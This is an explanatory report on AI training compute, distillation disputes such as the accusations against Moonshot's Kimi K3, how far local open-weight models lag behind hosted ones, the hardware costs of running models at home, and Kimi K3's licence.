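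Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the day of Kaplan's disclosure that a large part of the company's recent gains in ability came from better algorithms and not just more computing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that computing remained an important foundation for research. The effects of algorithms and computing are hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take up much of Anthropic's computing budget. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger.

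This makes the size of a training run a poor way for regulators to identify powerful models. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would fall below even the lower threshold.

### Distillation: learning from a better model's answers

A developer can save more through distillation, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller versions of R1. It fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba Cloud and Meta, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning that DeepSeek generated with the partly trained R1, and it kept only the examples with correct answers. The new models did better than Alibaba's and Meta's own instruction-tuned versions.

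According to the published numbers, the examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the full set had 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each model on it two or three times. At V3's cost per operation, three passes would cost about $900 for a model with 7 billion parameters and $9,200 for one with 70 billion. The real cost was probably higher, because small jobs rarely use chips as efficiently as large ones, but a small company could afford several times these amounts.

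Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone with enough hardware can generate more such examples, and DeepSeek cannot stop them. A hosted provider can at least look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an "industrial" scale. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts. That averages about 670 per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily match, so the accounts could go unnoticed for a while. In April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

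In July 2026 the US government made a more specific accusation about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published the story. Chinese officials had earlier dismissed similar complaints as groundless.

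The dates made some observers doubt that K3 was distilled from Fable. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) notes that Fable came out on 1 July and that Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. An anonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Fifteen days is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it might be long enough for a last round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek needed only about 80 hours for the training run that turned its prepared base model into R1.

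The evidence that K3 learned from Claude in some form is better. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. But Moonshot could have caused this by distilling an older Claude model or by training on web pages that contain Claude's answers. K3 therefore probably learned from Claude's output, but the public evidence does not establish that this output came from Fable or how much it improved K3.

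Even a large distillation campaign wouldn't have given Moonshot a copy of Fable. Moonshot still had to train a very large model of its own, and distillation could mainly save it the trouble of finding good examples and methods.

### Do cheaply trained models catch up?

Some economists of AI expect the leaders' advantage to shrink even without distillation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each increase in computing brings a smaller improvement, so "meek" models, those with limited computing budgets, will approach the performance of the best. The paper concludes that this would happen even if the leading companies could increase their computing exponentially faster than everyone else.

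An invented example shows how that is possible. Suppose every tenfold increase in training computation removes 30% of a model's remaining errors on some test. If a follower has an error rate of 40%, a leader with 100 times as much computing has an error rate of 19.6%. The leader then increases its computing 1,000-fold and the follower only 100-fold. Their error rates fall to 6.7% and 19.6%, so the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 13, even though the leader now has 1,000 times as much computing. The gap shrinks because both error rates are approaching zero and the leader's cannot fall below it.

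Recent comparisons are consistent with Chinese models catching up somewhat. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Distillation, better algorithms and larger budgets would all shorten the lag, so the comparison alone doesn't establish which was responsible. If AI is improving faster, a four-month lag may also be as large a difference in ability as a longer lag was before.

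Gundlach and colleagues treat training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a reasonable proxy for important abilities. Kaplan published figures that cast doubt on this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference, and followers can use it too, as DeepSeek did with R1 for under $300,000. Kaplan's figures therefore show that the proxy is poor, but not that large budgets will keep their advantage.

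The choice of measure also affects whether gaps between models close. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so two models that both keep improving must end up close together. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the "meek models" argument to computation used for answering, and separates bounded measures from unbounded ones. One unbounded measure is the length of task that a model can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR estimates from how long the task takes a person. So far, using more computation on each task has brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure as well, but models need not converge on it because it has no upper limit.

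Small differences in accuracy can still matter a great deal on long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time. A customer with such a job would have good reason to keep paying for the better model, even if the cheaper one would seem to have caught up on a test of single steps.

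## How soon frontier performance reaches a laptop

DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB at 8 bits per weight, more than five times the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro. People who want to run a model on their own computer have to choose a smaller one, and small models match the best hosted models only after a delay. The main estimate of this delay is 6 to 12 months, but its reliability depends on which models the researchers compared and on what tasks.

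### The lag on a gaming card

Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card. The cards were Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and sold for under $2,500.

To find the largest model each card could hold, Epoch AI assumed four-bit weights, a context of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for other software. This gave limits of about 27 billion parameters for the older card and 40 billion for the newer one. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models within these limits and another to the scores of the best models overall. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, based on data up to August 2025.

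| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. By July 2025 the best hosted model, xAI's Grok 4, was at 87%.

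The first three results in the table are close together partly because the Intelligence Index includes the other two tests. The longest lag comes from the only measure based on people's preferences. The small models were catching up on that measure too, gaining about 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

### The best model on a 128 GB laptop

Apple's laptops share one pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor, so they can hold much larger models than a gaming card can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at 5 tokens a second or faster. Its scores come from the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. Over the two years, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB and its memory bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB a second.

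| Date | Best model on the laptop | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 |

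The entry for March 2025 looks like a mistake. Qwen 2.5 72B still fitted on the laptop, so by the article's rule the best score cannot have fallen. This doesn't affect the overall rise from 10 to 47.

The article describes that rise as a doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison isn't very meaningful, because a score of 20 on an index doesn't represent twice as much of anything as a score of 10. At that rate, the score would reach 102 by May 2027, but the article predicts roughly 75.

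The figures show that people could get a far better model without buying a new computer. DeepSeek V4 Flash reads so little memory per token that even the 2023 laptop could run it. If all 13 billion active parameters were stored at 8 bits, which is more than the laptop version uses, a memory bandwidth of 400 GB a second would allow at most about 31 tokens a second. However, the figures don't measure how far laptop models lag behind hosted ones, because hosted models improved over the same two years.

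### Better models in the same memory

Until the summer of 2025, the best models for this laptop were dense ones with about 70 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the laptop had to read about 40 GB from memory for each token, which limited the M4 Max version to between 8 and 12 tokens a second. A dense model twice as large would have fitted in memory but run at half that speed.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, takes up 63 GB but generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same chip, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. OpenAI published the weights in a four-bit format, so a laptop owner runs the same file as a hosting company and loses almost no quality to quantization.

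DeepSeek V4 Flash needed heavier compression. At four bits each, its 284 billion parameters would take 142 GB, too much for the laptop. A programmer known as antirez posted an 80.8 GB version, which averages about 2.3 bits per parameter. It stores most of the experts at roughly two bits and keeps eight bits for the parts of the model that every token passes through. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, mixing formats like this preserves quality much better than rounding all parameters to the same precision.

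Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B came out in April 2026, two days before DeepSeek's model, and scored 46, one point lower. The dense model takes up 15 GB at four bits, so it would also fit on a 24 GB gaming card. The article credits better training data and reinforcement learning. If a model can come that close with a tenth of the parameters, better training has probably mattered at least as much as fitting more parameters into memory.

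Qwen improved partly by reasoning at length before answering, which makes the user wait longer. On the newest MacBook Pro, it generates at most about 41 tokens a second. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models' outputs can average 20,000 tokens, and an answer of that length would take at least eight minutes.

### A million single questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested local models on just over a million questions. About half were prompts people typed into ChatGPT. Nearly all the others were reasoning problems, and the remaining 38,500 came from two standard tests. Each question was asked on its own, with no follow-up.

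The best local model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 23.2% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 48.7% in 2024, and gpt-oss-120B on 71.3% in 2025. The paper describes these as the shares of questions on which the local model beat or equalled frontier models, but the marking was less demanding. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared the local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and counted a tie as a success. The researchers checked all other answers against a key. So the 71.3% does not mean that gpt-oss-120B was as good as GPT-5 on seven questions out of ten.

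The hardware also changed between years. Mixtral ran on a card with 24 GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120B ran on an Apple computer with 128 GB. The study excluded models with more than 20 billion active parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model represented 2024 instead of Llama 3 70B, which the largest MacBook Pro could run that year. Some of the rise therefore comes from larger models and more memory, and the figure for 2024 is probably too low.

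The best local model handled 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. Someone who mostly wants help with letters or recipes may already notice little difference between a local model and a hosted one, but an engineer would probably notice a gap.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also give a higher figure, 88.7%, for local models as a group. This figure assumes that every question goes to whichever of more than 20 models answers it best, and nobody can choose that well without knowing the answers in advance.

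### What the hardware costs and how fast it runs

A later paper, *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), presents OpenJarvis, a system for running AI assistants on home computers. The paper lists approximate retail prices from April 2026 and speeds for 8-bit models given a long prompt of 32,000 tokens. Four-bit versions would usually run faster.

| Hardware | Memory | Price | Model | Tokens per second |
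|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT (card only) | 16 GB | $599 | Qwen3.5-9B | 50.5 |
| Intel Arc Pro B70 (card only) | 32 GB | $949 | Qwen3.5-27B | 16.6 |
| Apple Mac Mini M4 | 24 GB | $999 | Qwen3.5-9B | 9.5 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max desktop | 128 GB | $1,999 | Qwen3.5-27B | 7.0 |
| Apple Mac Studio M4 Max | 128 GB | $3,499 | Qwen3.5-122B | 45.2 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 | Qwen3.5-122B | 20.1 |

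The Mac Studio runs a 122-billion-parameter model faster than the Ryzen desktop runs one with 27 billion, because the larger model is a mixture of experts with only about 10 billion active parameters. Users also have to wait for the computer to process the prompt before it generates any text. For the long prompt, this took 90 seconds on the Mac Mini and 2 seconds on the Radeon card.

Windows laptops are getting similar amounts of memory. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reported in July 2026 that more than thirty laptops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, from makers including Dell, HP and Lenovo, were due that autumn. The chip supports up to 128 GB of shared memory, enough for models of roughly 120 billion parameters.

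Gaming cards are faster than these machines when the model fits in the card's memory. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports 151 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compared with about 55 on two recent Apple machines. But a dense 70-billion-parameter model at four bits did not fit in the card's 32 GB. With a quarter of the model moved to the computer's main memory, the speed dropped to 2.3 tokens a second. An Apple M3 Ultra with 96 GB ran the same model at 13.1. Compressing the model to about three bits per weight made it fit on the Nvidia card and raised the speed to 46.5, with some loss of quality. These tests used prompts of about 500 tokens at most, so they are weak evidence of performance on long documents.

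Many people have neither a large graphics card nor a new Apple computer. In *Capacity over TFLOPS*, Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026) ran a four-bit model with 27 billion parameters on the main processors of two ordinary machines. A desktop with a 2022 processor produced 2.36 tokens a second, and a portable workstation with a 2018 processor produced 0.62. At those speeds, a 500-token reply would take about three and a half minutes on the desktop and more than 13 on the workstation. A 6,000-token response from a reasoning model would take the workstation more than two and a half hours.

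That is too slow for conversation but may be fine for work that can run overnight. Yune and colleagues have clinics in mind, which could summarise patient records without sending them to another company. The model's memory use peaked at 20 to 25 GB, so a computer with 16 GB would not have had enough.

### Who runs models at home, and why

For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) closely read 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. The forum attracts enthusiasts, so it is better evidence of why people run models locally than of how common the practice is.

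Control was a recurring reason for running models locally. One member complained that a provider had changed its model without warning and broken their work, which cannot happen with a model stored on the user's own computer. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. The privacy concern is realistic. The Atlantic Council reports that in January 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations that were suing it 20 million stored ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

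Members also wanted models that would not refuse requests. They used "uncensored" versions for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and objected to companies deciding what was safe for them. Many thought open models added little risk, because people with bad intentions would exist anyway. But a capable model might make those people more effective.

Running a model at home saves money for only some users. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest provider would have charged $400. The electricity came to a quarter of a cent per million tokens, compared with 10 cents or more for a laptop that serves one person. The member was processing text in bulk, where batching lowers the cost per token at home as it does in a data centre.

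Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the average cost of a query to Claude Opus 4.6 at $0.009, so a $3,499 Mac Studio would have to replace about 389,000 queries to recover its price. At 100 queries a day, that would take more than ten years, even with free electricity. Someone who spends $2,000 a year on AI services, or who needed a new computer anyway, could start saving money much sooner.

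The forum's members said people were put off because the software was hard to install, open models were weaker in many languages, and hosted models were cheaper for very long documents. Programs such as LM Studio have made installation easier, but users still have to know which file fits their computer.

### Reasons to expect a longer lag

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to well-known tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. The 12-month result from LMArena fits this explanation, since tuning a model to please thousands of different people is harder than tuning it to a fixed list of questions. The result isn't proof, because people's preferences also reflect things like style and tone.

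Published scores also overstate how well local models perform on a laptop, because they usually come from full-precision versions on data-centre hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a dense model loses 1 to 3 index points at four bits. The best laptop score rose by about 1.5 points a month over the two years, so the loss equals three weeks to two months of progress. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at around two bits, loses somewhat more. Qwen3.6 27B's published score is one point lower, but it could well be the better model on a laptop.

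Long texts are a bigger problem for gaming cards. Epoch AI allowed for 8,000 tokens of context, but a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs more than twice as much memory for its cache. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the largest model that fits falls from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion on the RTX 5090, and from 27 billion to about 11 billion on the older card. A 128 GB laptop has more than enough memory, but it slows down by 30% to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens.

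Single questions are also easier than the work people now give to AI agents, which use tools and take many steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in two popular assistant programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. They tested the programs on PinchBench, a set of 23 tasks such as managing a calendar or handling email, and on 50 questions from GAIA, which call for web searches and several steps of reasoning.

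| Program and test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B, same program | Qwen3.5-9B in OpenJarvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, PinchBench | 96.0% | 62.3% | 88.4% |
| OpenClaw, GAIA | 58.0% | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| Hermes Agent, PinchBench | 93.5% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| Hermes Agent, GAIA | 55.1% | 22.4% | 40.8% |

The last column shows results for the same small model after the researchers adapted the prompts, tool descriptions and settings to it. This removed more than half of the drop, so much of it came from software that others had designed around Claude. On GAIA, a gap of 14 to 17 percentage points remained, which the researchers attributed to the limits of a 9-billion-parameter model.

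A larger local model did much better. Across eight tests of assistant work, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 80.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.5%. But some of those tests were too easy to separate the best models. On PinchBench, all three hosted models and three of the local ones scored 100%. Qwen3.5-122B was further behind on harder work. On a test of long research reports, it scored 80.5% and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 95.9%.

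Some of Epoch AI's choices may overstate the lag. It considered only models that fit entirely on one graphics card, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. A laptop with 128 GB of memory has four times as much as the RTX 5090 and can run those models well. The data also end in August 2025, before the improvements of 2026. For questions with short answers, 6 to 12 months still seems a reasonable estimate. For long agent tasks on a computer an ordinary household might own, a year or more is a safer assumption.

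### Open-weight models of any size

Estimated delays are shorter for the best open-weight models, because those models do not have to fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, would need more than a terabyte of memory at four bits per weight.

| Estimate | Open models compared | Date of data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, four tests | Fit on one gaming card | To August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
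| Epoch AI, general ability | Any size | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Any size | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | Any size | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For the four-month estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. This standard is generous because an open model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

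The four-month average is slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, so a comparison of public models omits them.

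The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag is presumably even longer for models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Time to prepare

Providers can watch for dangerous uses of a hosted model, such as breaking into computer systems, but they can't do this when people run an equally capable model at home. The lag between hosted models and those that run on a laptop gives regulators and defenders a limited period to prepare for an ability they have already seen.

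Software companies can use the best hosted models during that period to search their own products for flaws. Suppose a company needs one month to learn what a new model can do, two months to find and fix flaws in its products, and three months to get customers to install the repairs. The work takes six months, so the company finishes a month early if the lag is seven months and two months late if the lag is four. Speeding up repairs by a month therefore helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month, and the company has more control over repairs.

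There is little evidence so far of how much harm follows. Polls for Epoch AI in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring about a hosted model whose provider could supervise its use, but we can't infer from it what would happen with a similar model on home computers.

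Legislation often takes longer than the lag. The UK's offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images was still not in force nearly three months after final approval of the Act that created it, on top of the time Parliament took to pass the Act. A government that waits until an ability reaches laptops will almost certainly act too late. It can start earlier if developers share test results before they release a model, which gives it the extra months between testing and release.

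An average lag is also a poor guide to when a capability will arrive, because progress on the 128 GB laptop came in jumps. In April 2026, two models released within two days of each other both scored far above the best of six months before. The lag that matters to governments also depends on who might misuse a model. A criminal group or hostile state with its own servers can use the largest open-weight models as soon as they are released, so the shorter lag of about four to seven months applies to them. The longer lag applies to people who have only a gaming card or a laptop.

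## Kimi K3: free to download, too large to run at home

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023, began selling access to its language model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In its launch post, Moonshot ranked K3 slightly behind the best hosted models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with a fast connection can download K3 in an afternoon. Very few people own a computer that can run it at a useful speed, so most people who want to use it have to go through a hosting company.

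### A 1.56-terabyte download

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and Moonshot's model card and technical report give 104 billion active parameters. Some press reports, such as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026), put the number at about 50 billion, which is too low. That figure probably comes from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, which gives exactly 50 billion but leaves out the parts of the model that every token passes through. The attention layers alone take up about 72 GB, or 36 billion parameters at 16 bits each, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

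At four bits per weight, the usual formula gives a file of 1.4 terabytes (TB). The published files total 1.56 TB because they also contain scaling factors and some parts stored at higher precision. Some users quote 1.42 TB, which is the same size in binary units. The download takes about 3.5 hours at one gigabit per second and 35 hours at 100 megabits per second.

### How many chips it takes

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips with fast connections between them. The Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this hardware would cost at least $2.4 million, or about 17 million yuan. The chips alone would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, while an ordinary Chinese home has a supply of 8 to 12 kilowatts. The article also mentions a much lower estimate of 16 Nvidia H200 chips.

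The table applies the columnist's cost and power per chip, $37,500 and 700 watts, to smaller set-ups. An H200 has 141 GB of memory.

| H200 chips | Total memory | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 TB | $450,000 | 8 kW |
| 16 | 2.3 TB | $600,000 | 11 kW |
| 64 | 9.0 TB | $2.4 million | 45 kW |

Twelve H200s can hold the weights with only about 130 GB to spare. But H200s usually come in servers of eight, and the K3 guide from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, gives a start-up command for two such servers. The guide also lists a minimum of eight GB300s, newer chips with about twice the memory, and recommends more than one server for real customer traffic.

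The estimates differ mainly because they are for different numbers of users. LMSYS, which develops a rival serving program, generated about 113 tokens a second for a single user, and 423 with speculative decoding. Every additional conversation needs its own memory. With eight chips, each chip stores about 54 MB per conversation plus 27 KB for every token so far. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 2.8 GB on each chip, and one that fills K3's limit of about a million tokens takes 28 GB.

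LMSYS replayed real sessions of coding agents on eight GB300 chips to see how many they could handle. In the standard arrangement, each chip kept a full copy of the stored context. This left room for 1.5 million tokens, and speed dropped sharply at 16 simultaneous sessions. Dividing the context among the chips made room for 12.2 million tokens, and 48 sessions ran at a combined 541 tokens a second, or about 11 each. The smallest set-up in the table would be enough for a researcher asking short questions, but not for a company with hundreds of programmers.

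Moonshot recommends 64 chips for efficiency. Spreading the experts over more chips makes batching more effective, which lowers the cost per token, but only for an organisation with enough users to keep the chips busy.

### Buying chips or paying by the token

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so $2.4 million would buy 160 billion. At a million a day, one person would need 438 years to use them. A company whose 1,000 employees each used 200,000 a day would need a little over two years.

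The company would also have to keep its own chips busy to get its money's worth. At the rate LMSYS measured with 48 sessions, 64 chips would take about 14 months of continuous work to generate 160 billion tokens. At only 40 hours a week, they would take nearly five years, by which time better models and chips would be available. Electricity for the chips would add about $59,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the company would need cooling and engineers.

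This comparison somewhat understates the case for buying chips, because it leaves out what customers pay for input. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input and 30 cents per million for text it has recently processed. Coding agents read far more than they write, so a company that uses them heavily would recover the cost of its chips sooner than the comparison suggests.

Renting chips by the hour is often better than buying them for organisations that want to run K3 privately but not all the time. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 16 H200s cost about $8,000 a week or $420,000 a year. The customer can modify the model and doesn't have to send prompts to Moonshot or another company that sells access to K3.

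### Who can use it in practice

Cloud companies were among the first to benefit. LMSYS names seven that used LMSYS software to serve K3, including Google Cloud, DigitalOcean and Nebius. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) also counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Moonshot needed the help because demand had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers for a time.

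People who use K3 through these companies can choose between suppliers, but the price isn't especially low. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 (Fortune, 2026). Most of the providers Willison saw charged the same as Moonshot, though that was only the first day. Firms selling an identical product usually undercut each other, and Moonshot's licence may be part of the reason most of these didn't.

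Large firms with their own data centres can run K3 on confidential documents without sending them to anyone. Few university departments could spend $600,000 on chips, but many could rent them for a week to study how the model works. They cannot do that with Claude or GPT, whose weights are private. A government could easily afford the recommended 64 chips and wouldn't need to announce that it was using them, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that few governments run K3.

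### A licence aimed at hosts

The licence Moonshot AI attached to K3 lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, with an exception for companies that sell access to it. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, whether from K3 or anything else, they must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A company that builds K3 into a specific feature of its own product doesn't count as selling access. A product that uses K3 must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

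Neither condition applies to purely internal use, whatever the company's size, or to using K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that sells access to models exceeds it. Earlier Kimi licences required large companies to display the model's name but did not require hosts to make a deal with Moonshot. Moonshot has used the new condition to seek up to 30% of the revenue from K3 in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. At $15 per million tokens, a 30% share would be $4.50. Outlook Business reports that the Chinese firm Chinasoft International had already agreed to share revenue.

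The licence gives Moonshot a way to earn back some of the cost of training after publishing the weights. Moonshot can realistically collect the fee because K3 is too large to run at home, so companies sell access to it, and Moonshot can find those companies through their advertising. A fee on Whisper would have been nearly impossible to collect from millions of laptop owners. If a host refuses to pay, Moonshot has no technical way to shut it off and would have to go to court.

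### What hosts can and cannot control

Companies that host K3 can monitor their customers' accounts and close them, as other hosting companies can. Contracts with Moonshot also make the larger hosts easier to regulate, which matters for US proposals to restrict Chinese models. Interconnected explains that US law may treat downloading weights as an exempt transfer of information, whereas a commercial agreement with a Chinese company is clearly a transaction that the government could block.

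But this power matters only if hosts choose to use it or a government makes them. K3's licence requires users to obey the law, but it doesn't require hosts to check who their customers are or what they ask for. Moonshot could add such duties to its separate agreements with hosts, but small hosts don't need an agreement. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another, perhaps in a different country.

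Chip rental is harder to supervise. The cloud company knows who is paying, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer's software does. An organisation that owns its servers has no outside host, and the exemption for internal use means it doesn't need Moonshot's agreement either.

Such organisations can also retrain the model. LMSYS trained a LoRA add-on for K3 on 64 GB300s in 12 hours, which would cost about $4,600 at an assumed $6 per chip-hour. The adapted model solved 23 of 30 competition maths problems, up from 13, though some of that gain may come from learning to finish within the test's 4,096-token limit. The same method could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and a criminal group with substantial funds could afford it.

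### K3 on personal machines

A few enthusiasts have run K3 on hardware they own. The cheapest attempt used a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory and a program called WASTE, whose developers described the setup on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. WASTE keeps the parts of the model needed for every token in memory and reads the experts chosen for each token, about 17 GB, from the laptop's drive. It produces roughly one token every three seconds.

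0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a home machine with 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, made the fastest of these attempts. He connected four Apple desktops with 512 GB of memory each, which together had cost more than $60,000, according to MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*.

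K3 always reasons before it answers, so the table shows how long each machine would take to generate 6,000 tokens. The speed for Moonshot's hosted service comes from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026).

| Machine | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Time for 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB MacBook Pro | About 3 | 0.33 | 5 hours |
| Home machine with 768 GB | About 2 | 4 | 25 minutes |
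| Four Mac Studios | About 2.3 | 14.7 | 7 minutes |
| Moonshot's hosted service | 4 | 32.9 | 3 minutes |

The four Mac Studios are fast enough for conversation but less suited to agents. Ziskind's cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a hosted service running other models finished in 15 minutes. The cluster processed prompts at 238 tokens a second, so a 100,000-token prompt would take seven minutes.

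All three home set-ups use compressed copies that are less accurate than the original. WASTE's developers measured an average error of 19.4% in the experts' weights when each weight was stored in three bits. This doesn't mean that 19.4% of answers are wrong, and the developers report that the model still gets facts right. However, there is little evidence of how well these copies handle long tasks.

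### How long the barrier will last

More compression is unlikely to bring K3 to ordinary laptops. Volunteers shrank LLaMA to about a quarter of its size by cutting each weight from 16 bits to four, but Moonshot had already trained K3 to work at four bits. Unsloth offers a four-bit version in another format, and *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by vcruz305, offers a version at between one and two bits. Even at one bit per weight, K3 would be 350 GB. Fitting it into a laptop's 128 GB of memory would require about a third of a bit per weight and leave no memory for anything else.

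Newer hardware will not make Kimi K3 practical to run at home soon either. Holding the published weights takes about 12 times the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro, which did not rise between 2024 and 2026. Apple has discontinued the Mac Studio that Ziskind used.

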